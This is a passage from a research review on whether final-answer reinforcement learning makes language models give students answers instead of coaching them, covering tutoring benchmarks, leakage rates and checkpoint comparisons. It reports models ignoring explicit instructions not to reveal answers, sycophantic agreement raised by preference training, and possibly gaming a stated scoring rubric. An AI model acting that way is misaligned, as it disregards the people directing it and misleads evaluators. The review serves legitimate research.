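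Long reasoning clearly contributes to the problem. Cutting off Qwen3-32B's reasoning at 2,000 tokens raised its score on altered AIME problems from 33% to 54%, but lowered its score on the original problems from 75% to 31%. The extra reasoning the model needed for ordinary hard problems also gave it more chances to disregard an unusual condition.

A student's message to a tutor might count as an altered problem, in which a familiar question about a discount comes with the unusual condition that the tutor should leave the solving to the student. A stubborn model could understand that condition and still ignore it. The analogy is limited because every test item has a correct final answer that the model is supposed to find. The models failed by solving the wrong problem, not by solving one they should have left to a student.

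### Evidence in the other direction

Reinforcement learning can also make a model follow instructions better if the reward depends on following them. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), Dash, Clavier and colleagues trained a Cohere model on 56,339 prompts containing explicit instructions. A language model wrote a checklist of requirements for each prompt. A second model judged each response against the checklist, and the reward was the share of requirements the response met. For example, a response with the right number of bullet points and the required keyword, but with a forbidden word, would meet two of three requirements and receive a reward of two-thirds.

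The model's score on IFEval, a standard test of checkable instructions, rose from 73.9% to 85.0%. With a program checking the instructions directly, it reached 88.9%. Accuracy on 500 competition maths problems also rose, from 87.6% to 90.2%, although the training contained no maths. Dash and colleagues used GRPO, the same algorithm that slightly reduced instruction-following in the MathIF experiments. That reduction is therefore more likely to come from what the reward leaves out, or from the long reasoning it encourages, than from reinforcement learning itself.

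The gain may not extend to a request as open-ended as "guide the student", because the training prompts used the same 25 types of instruction as the test. It also depended on using a large outside model, with 120 billion parameters, as the judge. When the original model judged the responses, the score did not improve. A version that learned to judge its own work during training reached 77.0%, but only after the researchers added safeguards to stop it from approving everything.

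Tülu 3 is another reason for caution. Its RLVR stage already rewarded the model for following checkable instructions about form, yet the model still abstained less often on questions it should have left open.

Reasoning can make some models better at following instructions. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) gave familiar Mandarin words new meanings and asked models to translate sentences containing them. A prompt might define the word for "programmer" as "apple". In one version, the prompt told the model to ignore the new definition and use what it knew about Mandarin. GPT-5.5 gave the familiar meaning 67.7% of the time with reasoning off and 97.0% of the time with reasoning on. With reasoning on, it never gave the new meaning alone. It still used the new meanings almost every time when the prompt introduced them without telling it to ignore them.

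In two Qwen3 models, by contrast, reasoning increased the use of the new meanings across all the prompts, from 56.7% to 98.6% in the smaller model and from 88.4% to 99.6% in the larger one. A fifth of these prompts included an instruction to ignore the definition. Even if the other 1.4% of the smaller model's responses all came from that fifth, it still used the new meaning in about 93% of the prompts with that instruction.

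Wu and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in already trained models, so these results, like most of Jang's, do not isolate the effect of training. They do rule out a simple account in which reasoning makes models ignore unusual information in a prompt. The larger Qwen3 model in this study, Qwen3-32B, is the same one that treated infertile rabbits as fertile. With its thinking mode on, it ignored an unfamiliar condition in the puzzles but stuck to an unfamiliar definition in the translations. How a model handles an instruction seems to depend on the task and on the rest of its training, so neither GPT-5.5's improvement nor Qwen3's decline shows how reasoning models behave in general.

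### An impossible problem and a withheld answer

The before-and-after evidence concerns problems that a model should not answer because it cannot solve them. A coaching tutor can solve the problem, so it needs a different skill. To ask "How large was the discount?", a model must notice that a fact it needs is missing. To ask a student "20% of which price?" when it already knows the answer, it must judge what the student can work out and leave that part to them.

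A model could learn the first skill without the second. In the mixed training that Song and colleagues used, "I don't know" earned a reward only when a problem had no answer, so the models were trained to hold back on those problems and solve all the others. Given the student's $48 and a problem with all its numbers, such a model would have no more reason to coach than before. The training might even strengthen its tendency to solve any problem that can be solved.

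The decline in refusals has at least three possible causes, and its relevance to coaching depends on which is correct. Training may strengthen a general preference for replies that end in an answer. It may teach the model to expect that every problem has an answer, which is a reasonable conclusion after thousands of problems that did. In tutoring, that expectation is usually correct, as it is for the $50 shirt, and does no harm by itself. Or training may only make the phrase "I don't know" less likely, because the phrase never earned a reward.

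Song and colleagues found that refusals also fell on factual questions after training on maths alone. A penalty on the phrase would explain that more easily than an expectation about maths problems. The Tülu 3 result is some evidence against the penalty, because any wording that declines to give a definite answer counts as abstaining on *AbstentionBench*. A general preference for answering fits both results, and it is the only one of the three explanations that predicts a tutor will be quicker to tell the student the answer is $50.

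## Whether strong problem solvers make weaker tutors

If final-answer training makes models quicker to give answers, the models that solve the most problems might also be the quickest to tell a student that the shirt cost $50. Several research groups have scored finished models on teaching, and some have also scored the same models on problem solving. These comparisons can show whether good solvers tend to be poor tutors, although the result depends heavily on what each study counts as good teaching. They cannot isolate the effect of one stage of training.

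### Two benchmarks that report a trade-off

*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) measured solving as accuracy on 1,319 grade-school word problems. It measured teaching with 1,150 short conversations in which a student makes a mistake and a human teacher replies. Each model wrote its own reply to the student, and a small reward model, Ped-RM, scored both replies for pedagogy. Each model's result is the share of conversations in which its reply scored higher than the teacher's.

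Ped-RM learned from pairs of replies to the same conversation. For a conversation x with a better reply y₁ and a worse reply y₂, its training minimized

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − m),

where r is the pedagogy score, σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and m is a margin that can be zero. The quantity is small only when the better reply scores well above the worse one. The better replies asked guiding questions or probed the student's understanding, while many of the worse ones contained part of the solution. For the student who answered $48, "20% of which price?" should therefore beat a reply that works out 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50. A model that always gives the full solution will do badly almost by definition, however clear its explanation.

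On 482 test pairs, Ped-RM preferred an expert teacher's reply to a novice's 84% of the time. Reward models built to judge ordinary chat replies did only slightly better than chance. People's preferences for chat replies may be a poor guide to good tutoring.

| Model | Word problems solved | Replies that beat the teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 63% |
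| GPT-4o | 90% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 88% | 6% |

Macina, Daheim and colleagues conclude that subject expertise and teaching appear to trade off. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which its developers specialized for maths, is the most striking example of this. The general models do not follow the same pattern. Solving scores rose by 31 points from the smallest Llama to the largest, while teaching scores barely changed. LearnLM 1.5 Pro, which Google adapted for teaching, had the best solving score (94%) and tied for the best teaching score (64%).

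Across the eight models in the benchmark, including three adapted for tutoring, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.06. Excluding Qwen2.5-Math raises it to about +0.33. Eight models are too few for either figure to be reliable, but the change shows that the apparent trade-off depends heavily on one model.

*From Solver to Tutor* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison because its benchmark, KMP-Bench, includes general and maths-tuned versions of the same Qwen2.5 models at two sizes. To measure solving, the researchers gave each model a problem and two progressively harder follow-ups in one conversation, and recorded its accuracy on the second follow-up. To measure teaching, they cut tutoring dialogues off just before one of the tutor's turns and asked the model to write that turn. The instructions described the student and named the principle the reply should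 follow, such as questioning or explanation.

A judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then compared the reply with the original tutor's turn on four general criteria and three more for each teaching principle involved. The teaching score averages the tested model's win rates, with half the weight on the general criteria and half on six teaching principles. In a check on 300 replies, the judge agreed with human annotators on about 90% of the criteria.

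| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-Math-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving the last problem | 71.0 | 76.1 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| Teaching overall | 54.7 | 23.6 | 58.3 | 30.8 |
| Questioning | 49.7 | 25.5 | 54.0 | 29.5 |
| Explanation | 74.2 | 41.7 | 77.3 | 51.3 |
| Diagnosing student errors | 34.9 | 3.4 | 65.8 | 53.8 |

The maths versions solved slightly more problems but taught much worse, which seems to strongly support a trade-off. However, the individual scores suggest that a habit of solving is only part of the cause. That habit should hurt questioning much more than explanation, since a full solution is a kind of explanation, but the maths versions lost about 24 points on questioning and between 26 and 33 on explanation. They were also worse at diagnosing a student's error, which meant finding the first wrong step, giving the reason for it and correcting the solution.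 Maths tuning seems to have made these models worse at tutoring conversations in general.

It is also unclear which part of the tuning caused this. A developer can specialize a model for maths with new text, worked examples and reinforcement learning, and comparing the finished versions doesn't separate their effects.

KMP-Bench shows no consistent trade-off between solving and teaching across models from different developers. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest solving score, 91.2, but its teaching score of 41.1 was the same as that of Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 50.1 on solving. DeepSeek-V3 (73.1) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (72.5), both highly capable general models, had the highest teaching scores.

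### A favourable comparison with expert tutors

Abdulsalam and Aroyehun reached a more encouraging conclusion in *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (December 2025). They analysed 2,444 replies to students' mistakes in 296 maths dialogues. The replies came from expert teachers, novice tutors and seven language models. Human annotators had rated whether each reply identified the mistake, showed where it was, offered guidance and made clear what the student should do next. Each rating ran from 0 to 2, so a reply could score up to 8.

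Some student mistakes are harder to respond to than others, so Abdulsalam and Aroyehun compared each reply's score with the average score for replies to the same student message. Expert teachers scored above average and novices well below it. Larger language models generally did better than smaller ones and came close to the experts, although Mistral 7B also did well. Phi-3, a small model, scored about as badly as the novices.

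None of the four ratings penalizes giving the answer away. Suppose a tutor told the student who answered $48: "You took 20% of the sale price, but the discount came off the original price. Divide 40 by 0.8 and you get $50." That reply identifies the mistake, locates it and explains how to fix it, so it could earn most of the 8 points. The question "20% of which price?" might earn fewer because it explains less, but Ped-RM should score it higher. The same model can therefore get different results in the study and on MathTutorBench without either being wrong.

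The language models were less likely than expert teachers to press students to reconsider an answer or explain their reasoning, which matters for coaching. Replies that did press students tended to receive higher ratings than other replies to the same message. However, Abdulsalam and Aroyehun used a trained classifier to detect these moves, and its scores for pressing students on accuracy matched human labels only a little better than chance (an AUC of 0.61, where 0.5 is chance).

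The seven models included GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Phi-3, and all of them predate reasoning models. Their results show that a model can be good at explaining mistakes without being equally good at making the student think, but they don't test how reasoning training affects either ability.

### Hinting at a bug without fixing it

*CSTutorBench* (Lane and Kageler, 2026) tested more recent models, including several reasoning models, as programming tutors. In its scenarios, students aged 11 to 14 program a virtual underwater robot by dragging blocks together. A typical bug is a missing "forever" loop, so the robot checks its sensor only once. If the tutor asks how many times the robot checks its sensor, instead of telling the student to add the loop, the student still has to work out the fix.

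Eight of the 17 questions test whether a tutor can guide a student towards a fix without giving it away. Each model answered each question once, with a prompt that told it not to give away answers. Claude Sonnet 4 scored each reply from 0 to 2, for a maximum total of 16 points, and a human reviewer checked every score.

| Score for hinting | Points out of 16 | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13 | Gemma 4 31B, Gemma 3 27B, Nemotron 120B |
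| 75% | 12 | Gemma 4 E4B |
| 69% | 11 | Qwen3.5 9B, Qwen3.6 35B, DeepSeek-R1 8B |
| 56% | 9 | Gemma 3 4B |
| 44% | 7 | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
| 6% | 1 | gpt-oss 20B, OLMo 3 7B |

With so few questions, the gap between 69% and 81% is only two points and could easily be chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the gap between one point and eleven.

These scores do not fit a simple rule that reasoning training makes models give answers away. Among the reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss gave direct solutions almost every time, but DeepSeek-R1 8B and NVIDIA's Nemotron did about as well as the best models in the test. Gemma 3 27B, which writes no hidden reasoning before its reply, tied with Nemotron. Size also explains little, since the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 matched the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6.

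Dividing models into those with and without final-answer training would be difficult, because most of the newer ones have probably had some. They differ in how much they had, on which problems, and what came afterwards. DeepSeek-R1 8B is also hard to classify because it learned to reason by imitating the full-sized R1.

Qwen3-Coder, which specializes in writing code, fits the idea of a trade-off better. It scored 25 points below the two general Qwen models on hinting. Like the maths-tuned Qwen2.5 models, it also had weaknesses besides giving away solutions. It scored 0% for conciseness and 18% for formatting because it wrote long, technical replies unsuited to the age group.

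Lane and Kageler describe gpt-oss as having a "helpfulness compulsion" and suggest that training on human feedback probably reinforced it. They did not test this, and final-answer training is an equally plausible explanation. Their results show that an explicit instruction was not enough to stop gpt-oss giving answers away. They had already expanded the prompt's teaching advice from about 50 words to 400, including advice to guide students towards discovery. The expansion raised the overall scores of 10 of the 11 models by an average of 11 points, while Qwen3-Coder lost 1.5 points. Lane and Kageler wrote the new prompt after seeing the models' weaknesses on the same 17 questions, so the gains may be smaller on new ones.

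### How often untrained tutors hand over the solution

Most of these tests judge a single reply, but a tutor who asks a good question now may still give the answer two turns later. Two papers from ETH Zurich measured answer leakage over whole dialogues between a tutor and a simulated student.

The earlier one, *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) by Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, reports leakage for three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct without tutor training. The 7-billion-parameter model leaked in 29% of dialogues, the 14-billion model in 42%, and the 72-billion model in 61%. Larger models usually solve more problems, so one would expect this pattern if solving ability interfered with coaching. On KMP-Bench, however, the 72-billion model had a slightly higher teaching score than the smallest one, at 58.3 against 54.7. A larger model may explain things better and also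 be more likely to explain too much.

In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina and colleagues tested newer models on 494 problems, giving each model the same plain prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the dialogues for leakage, which the paper defines to include leaving the student only trivial work.

| Model without tutor training | Dialogues with leakage |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 98% (unreliable) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 93% |
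| Qwen3.5-9B | 23% (unreliable) |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 17% (unreliable) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5% |

The figures marked unreliable come from models whose dialogues often broke off early. The two Qwen3.5 models also sent many empty messages. For the 4-billion-parameter version, 70% of turns reached the student empty. An empty turn can't leak an answer, so the model's 17% leak rate is not evidence that it avoids giving answers away.

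Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct appears in both papers, with leakage of 29% in the first and 93% in the second. The papers used different judges and definitions, and other parts of the test also differed. The two sets of figures are therefore not evidence that Qwen3-14B leaks more than Qwen2.5-72B, or that Qwen3.8-27B leaks less than Qwen2.5-7B did in 2025. Comparisons within one paper are safer. The choice of judge can affect scores considerably. When Lane and Kageler tried Phi-4, a small model, as an automatic scorer, it gave 91–96% to a set of replies that a human rater scored at 61%.

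In the 2026 paper, Qwen3.8-27B and the two Gemini models gave away the solution in fewer than one dialogue in ten, although all three can produce long reasoning before they reply. This is evidence against the idea that strong solvers necessarily give answers away. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 5% deserves some caution because it judged its own dialogues, but Qwen3.8-27B did not.

In the same paper, Macina and colleagues also had the models write one reply in the middle of 500 recorded tutoring dialogues and scored it with Ped-RM. The replies from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct beat the human teacher's 60% of the time, yet this model leaked in 93% of its own full dialogues. This may be partly because a modest chance of leaking in each reply can make a leak nearly certain over a whole lesson. If a tutor had a 20% chance of leaking in each reply, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak in ten replies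 would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A benchmark that scores single replies would hardly detect this risk.

### Telling a model when to help

Leakage is a crude measure of how much a tutor helps, because a tutor can avoid giving the answer and still do nearly all the thinking. In one session annotated for TutorMoments, the Ai2 benchmark built from real tutoring transcripts, a student starting a new problem said they didn't need help, but the tutor still led them through every step with guiding questions. A teacher who read the transcript called this excessive help because the student never got to try the problem alone.

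The benchmark, described by Zhang, Ross and colleagues in *When Help is Unhelpful*, stops a transcript at a moment that teachers have marked and lets a language model take over as the tutor. The model writes three turns, and a simulated student replies to the first two. Zhang and colleagues used 520 such moments, half of which called for support and half for a push to think harder. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then described what the tutor had done and used that description to judge, yes or no, whether the tutor gave support, whether it pushed the student, and whether it helped too much.

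These judgements produce three scores: the share of support moments in which the tutor gave support without over-helping, the share of push moments in which it pushed without over-helping, and the share of all moments in which it avoided over-helping. A tutor that withheld all help would do well on the third score but badly on the first.

Each model took the test with two prompts. The plain prompt told it to "use everything you know about what makes great tutoring". The evaluation-aware prompt stated the rubric. It described how support differs from over-helping, and told the model to support a struggling student and push one who had mastered the basics.

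| Model | Avoids over-help: plain → aware | Pushes when appropriate: plain → aware |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.46 → 0.90 | 0.21 → 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.44 → 0.91 | 0.09 → 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.55 → 0.85 | 0.22 → 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.60 → 0.82 | 0.16 → 0.65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 → 0.62 | 0.09 → 0.49 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.17 → 0.67 | 0.05 → 0.53 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.19 → 0.60 | 0.02 → 0.40 |

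With the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 over-helped in more than 80% of moments and gave an appropriate push in fewer than 5%. The human tutors in the same transcripts scored 0.50 for avoiding over-help and 0.18 for pushing, within the range of the plainly prompted models. Ai2 points out that this does not mean the models are as good as human tutors in general, because the teachers had picked out weak moments in the human tutoring.

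Macina and colleagues ran a smaller version of the test, with 100 moments, a different simulated student and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. Stating the rubric raised the score for avoiding over-help from 0.67 to 0.97 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 0.52 to 0.81 for Qwen3.8-27B. Opus's starting score was well above the 0.46 in Ai2's test, so the exact figures again depend on the set-up. Both tests showed a large improvement, which makes it less likely that Ai2's judge, a Claude model, was simply favouring a Claude tutor.

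The result for Qwen3.8-27B also shows that a model that rarely leaks solutions can still help too much. With plain prompts, it leaked the solution in only 9% of dialogues but over-helped in nearly half of the TutorMoments situations. It seems to have learned to withhold answers, but not how much of the work to leave to the student.

### A default or an inability

A prompt does not change a model's weights, so a model that over-helps with one prompt and mostly stops with another must already have been able to behave differently. Over-helping therefore looks more like a default than an inability for the large general models in TutorMoments. This agrees with the evidence that final-answer training mainly changes which existing behaviours a model uses, but a prompt would also change a default created by pretraining or human feedback.

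The improvement may exaggerate how well the models judge a student's needs. The evaluation-aware prompt described what the scoring would reward, and a model could raise its scores by using the recommended moves everywhere. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare each tutor's mix of moves in support moments with its mix in push moments. A value of zero would mean the tutor used the same mix in both.

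For Claude Opus 4.8, the divergence was between 0.17 and 0.18 with the plain prompt and 0.18 with the evaluation-aware one, almost the same as for the human tutors. Its scores rose sharply, but it distinguished between the two kinds of moment hardly any more than before. Claude Sonnet 4.6's divergence rose from about 0.14 to more than 0.31, so the evaluation-aware prompt seems to have made its tutoring more responsive to the situation. GPT-5.5 rose from 0.05 to about 0.12 and remained less responsive than the human tutors.

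The prompted models also relied heavily on asking students to justify their answers, doing so 2.8 to 5.1 times as often as the human tutors. According to Ai2, the human tutors were much more likely to let the student work alone. A model may learn to ask for justification instead of giving solutions without learning when to leave a student alone.

The automatic scoring adds more uncertainty. On transcripts set aside for testing, at least one teacher had also criticized about 72% of the cases that Claude Opus 4.8 labelled as over-helping, and the model found 68% of the cases that teachers had noted. It was less reliable at detecting pushes. These errors could distort small differences between models, but they are unlikely to account for a rise from 0.17 to 0.67.

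Prompting did not work for every model in the other studies. A second version of MathTutorBench's teaching test instructs models to nudge the student, ask guiding questions and avoid overwhelming them. These instructions raised GPT-4o's share of winning replies from 50% to 82%, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B's only from 6% to 7%. In CSTutorBench, gpt-oss earned one point out of 16 for hinting despite a prompt not to give answers away. Low scores alone don't show whether such models lack the ability to coach or have a habit that an ordinary instruction cannot override.

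Qwen2.5-Math's failure is what we would expect if maths training had created a habit of solving problems that was hard to override. But its maths-tuned relatives in KMP-Bench were poor at explaining as well as questioning, and a 7-billion-parameter specialist may just be bad at following any instruction about conversation. Current general models respond to instructions much more readily. The newest in these tests, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B, are also far stronger problem solvers than Qwen2.5-Math, so high solving ability does not by itself make a model unable to withhold a solution.

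## Which stage of training produces the habit of answering

A model could pick up the habit of giving students answers such as "$50" at any stage of training, and for a different reason at each stage. Developers first train the model to predict text. They usually then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example replies, followed by training on preferences between replies. Reinforcement learning with a verifier often comes last. Comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved between stages, should show which reason is right.

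| Stage | Why it might teach a model to answer | When a model should start answering students more often |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Text often follows a question with its answer | Before any later training |
| SFT | Most example replies complete the task | After SFT, if the examples contain little coaching |
| Preference training | Judges favour the reply that helps most at once | After preference training |
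| Final-answer training | A reply without an answer earns nothing | After RLVR |

More than one explanation may be right. Pretraining could start the habit, and every later stage could strengthen it.

### Whom researchers blame

Macina and colleagues offer two explanations for the habit, pretraining text and human feedback on single replies. Both come from earlier work, and their experiments start from models that have already been through every stage of training. Lane and Kageler suspect human feedback for gpt-oss, but say that 11 models are too few to separate the effects of model family, tuning and size. Neither paper isolates the effect of final-answer rewards.

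Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that final-answer rewards cause a related fault. They found that Tülu 3 abstained less after RLVR, and proposed that training on a clear-cut reward affects how a model handles uncertain questions. Other researchers describe the fault without identifying its cause. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) calls reasoning models "passive solvers", and *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that such models fail to ask for missing information in incomplete maths problems.

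*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence on preference training. The researchers took real conversations, including English lessons, and had a model write its own version of each message from the expert (the teacher, in the lessons), given the same preceding text. GPT-4 then labelled the messages that asked a clarifying question, asked a follow-up question or acknowledged what the other person had said. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does not increase these behaviours and that preference training reduces them.

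One of their comparisons only partly supports that conclusion. In emotional-support chats, a Mistral model asked follow-up questions in 20.0% of its messages after SFT and 16.0% after preference training, each with a margin of error of about three points. Clarifying questions rose from 0.5% to 0.9% and acknowledgements from 12.1% to 19.1%. However, the model's choices matched the human supporters' less closely after preference training on all three measures. Preference training may therefore have changed when the model asked questions more than how many it asked.

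What a model learns in a training stage can matter more than the type of stage. In *Beyond Direct Answering* (2026), a model that had imitated Socratic dialogues leaked key terms in 26.7% of its conversations, while a much larger Qwen model without that training leaked them in 96.7%. Reinforcement learning with teaching rewards then halved the smaller model's leakage, but adding another component to the reward raised leakage by 10 percentage points.

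Preference training can also change the habit. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) compares a clarifying question with a direct answer only after a simulated user has replied to the question. A question like "20% of which price?" would be more likely to be preferred under that method than when a judge sees the question alone. These experiments show that developers can train the habit away at several stages, but they don't show which stage produced it.

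### What happens before and after final-answer training

Tülu 3 had many opportunities to learn the habit before RLVR began, because it was first trained to imitate hundreds of thousands of complete solutions. According to Lambert and colleagues' counts, about half of the 939,344 prompts in its SFT stage were maths or coding problems. GPT-4o wrote multi-step solutions for about 220,000 of the maths problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote programs for 35,000 of the coding problems.

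Direct preference optimization (DPO) came between SFT and RLVR. It trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely. In the 8-billion-parameter model, DPO changed the test scores more than RLVR did. It raised accuracy on grade-school maths by about 8 points, compared with about 3 for RLVR. On AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge compares a model's replies to general requests with another model's, DPO raised the score from 12.4 to 33.5, and RLVR raised it to 34.5. If a finished Tülu 3 model tells the student the answer is $50, any of the three stages could be responsible, and so could the pretraining of the underlying Llama model.

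In DeepSeek-R1, more training followed the first round of final-answer rewards. DeepSeek began with SFT on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, then rewarded correct answers and reasoning in a consistent language. A second SFT stage mixed reasoning with other tasks, such as writing. The last stage was more reinforcement learning, and in the final 400 of its 1,700 steps DeepSeek added general requests and a reward based on preferences. *DeepSeek-R1* reports scores after each stage:

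| After | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IFEval) | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First SFT | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| First reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Second SFT | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| Final reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

The first two rows are close to a before-and-after test of final-answer training. Maths accuracy rose by 15 points, instruction-following hardly changed, and one chat score rose while the other fell. DeepSeek concludes that this training had only a "limited influence" on benchmarks of user preference. This is mild evidence against a drastic change in how the model converses. But both chat benchmarks measure how well a reply satisfies a request, so a model that became quicker to give students the answer might lose no points.

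The final stage changed the chat scores far more, and its preference reward had the feature that Macina and colleagues criticize. DeepSeek trained the model that judged helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of replies, each pair answering a single request. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, had chosen the better reply in each pair. None of the pairs involved a reasoning problem, so any effect on maths tutoring would also have to carry over from other kinds of request.

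R1-Zero avoids these complications because final-answer training was its only stage after pretraining. But it scored only 24.7 on AlpacaEval 2, so a poor result in tutoring might reflect a general weakness in conversation. Other models trained mainly on maths share that weakness. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained models to reason before replying to everyday requests, then compared them with several maths-trained models of similar size. The maths-trained models scored 10 to 25 points lower on average in chat and creative writing. Some of them had learned by imitating another model's reasoning, so the gap does not measure the effect of final-answer rewards alone.

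### What the timing shows

Language models made poor tutors before final-answer training became common. Macina and colleagues cite work from as early as 2023 on tutors that gave solutions away too soon. Shaikh and colleagues ran their tests between July and November 2023, a year before the term RLVR was introduced. In the English lessons, GPT-3.5 asked a clarifying question in 0.57% of its messages, compared with 3.77% for the teachers. It asked follow-up questions almost as often as they did (11.6% against 12.0%), though often at different points. The test did not measure whether the model gave away answers, so it shows only that the model seldom checked what the student meant.

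The early reports of leakage are good evidence that a model can acquire the habit without final-answer training. They are not conclusive, because researchers had rewarded models for correct maths answers before 2024 and companies don't always disclose their training methods. The reports also don't show whether final-answer training makes an existing habit worse, as it would if, say, it raised the share of students who are given the solution from 60% to 80%.

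The low leakage of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-27B is also weak evidence that final-answer rewards are harmless, because their developers may have added other training that outweighed any harm. Only a comparison of the same model at different stages of training can separate the two effects.

### What successive checkpoints have shown

Researchers can make such comparisons only with models whose developers publish the checkpoints. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) explains that companies release only the finished version of a closed model, so nobody outside can separate the effect of the later training from everything else particular to the model. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists public checkpoints of Tülu 3 and of several generations of OLMo, a family of open models from Ai2, with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

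Several groups have used these checkpoints to trace other habits, and the results do not point to a single stage. The clearest evidence implicating final-answer training is that Tülu 3 abstained less often after RLVR. For OLMo 3 7B, however, *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reports that refusals increased at the preference stage and that RLVR then increased the share of factual claims that were supported. So RLVR does not always make a model's answers more reckless.

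Preference training is often blamed for another habit, agreeing with the user, and it does seem to strengthen that habit in at least one model. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) found that the base version of OLMo 3.1 32B was 19 points more likely to agree with an opinion when the user stated it. Later training raised the effect to 42 points, with the sharpest rise at the preference-training stage (DPO).

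Habits from SFT also tend to survive later training. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) followed Tülu 3 through the two stages after SFT and found that quirks it had learned from its SFT examples generally did not disappear. Some became stronger and others weaker, and the researchers found no rule that predicted which. If Tülu 3 learned to answer students by imitating those worked solutions, RLVR would probably not remove the habit, but might strengthen or weaken it.

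None of these comparisons involves a student, and no study found so far measures how often one model gives direct answers, questions or hints at different checkpoints. OLMo 3 7B would be an obvious model to start with, because it gave away almost every solution in CSTutorBench and its earlier checkpoints are public.

### The missing experiment

A researcher could begin by giving every OLMo 3 7B checkpoint the same tutoring prompts. The prompts should present the student's $48 in three versions, one with no instruction, one with an instruction to coach, and one with a request for the full solution. If RLVR raised the rate of full solutions only in the last version, it would have made the model more likely to comply with that request without harming its coaching. If the rate rose despite the instruction to coach, RLVR would have made the model less likely to follow that instruction. The judge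 should not know which checkpoint wrote each reply, and the test should include whole dialogues as well as single replies.

Every checkpoint must be able to solve the problems. Otherwise an early checkpoint might leak fewer answers only because it couldn't work out that the shirt cost $50, and RLVR would appear to cause leakage when it had only improved the model's maths.

Base models have not learned to hold a conversation, so *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) shows the base model three example exchanges before each prompt. In a tutoring test, such examples would prompt the model to do whatever they showed, whether asking guiding questions or giving solutions. The researcher could test with both kinds of example and report the results separately. Comparing checkpoints from just before and after RLVR avoids the problem, since both have already been through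 SFT.

OLMo 3 can also help separate the effect of the training from that of the long reasoning it encourages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tests the reasoning checkpoints normally and with an empty reasoning block that makes them reply at once. If a checkpoint gave students the answer in both conditions, long reasoning could not be the whole cause. The study also uses six versions of OLMo 3 that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which would show what reinforcement learning does without SFT or DPO before it.

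Published checkpoints can't fully isolate the effect of final-answer rewards, because Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 also received rewards for following instructions. To isolate it, a researcher would have to train two copies of the same checkpoint, one with only final-answer rewards and a control with a different reward but the same algorithm and number of steps.

Bhaskar and colleagues have trained models that come close to a suitable control. They used GRPO to train 7- and 8-billion-parameter models to reason before replying, as in RLVR, but scored the replies with a preference model. They also trained matching models that replied without reasoning. But their prompts were about 7,500 everyday requests, so their reasoning models would differ from one trained on maths in both prompts and reward. Another control should therefore be trained on the same maths problems but rewarded for something unrelated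 to the answer, such as keeping to a required format.

Because the copies start out identical, the effect of the final-answer reward is the difference between them after training:

effect = leakage after final-answer training − leakage after control training.

Suppose the original checkpoint leaks in 40% of dialogues, the copy with final-answer rewards in 55% and the control in 50%. A before-and-after comparison would show a 15-point increase from final-answer training, but only 5 of those points would be specific to its reward. To have an 80% chance of detecting even a 10-point difference, between 40% and 50%, the experiment would need about 390 independent dialogues per copy at the usual 5% significance threshold. Each type of training would also need several runs, because runs with the same reward can produce somewhat different models.

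The starting checkpoint matters too. For *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 ran 1,000 steps of RLVR on two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, one trained with SFT alone and the other with SFT and then DPO. The version with DPO did better overall, though the two scored about the same on tests that the reward targeted directly. Giving both versions the tutoring prompts would show whether preference training makes a model more likely to learn the habit from final-answer rewards.

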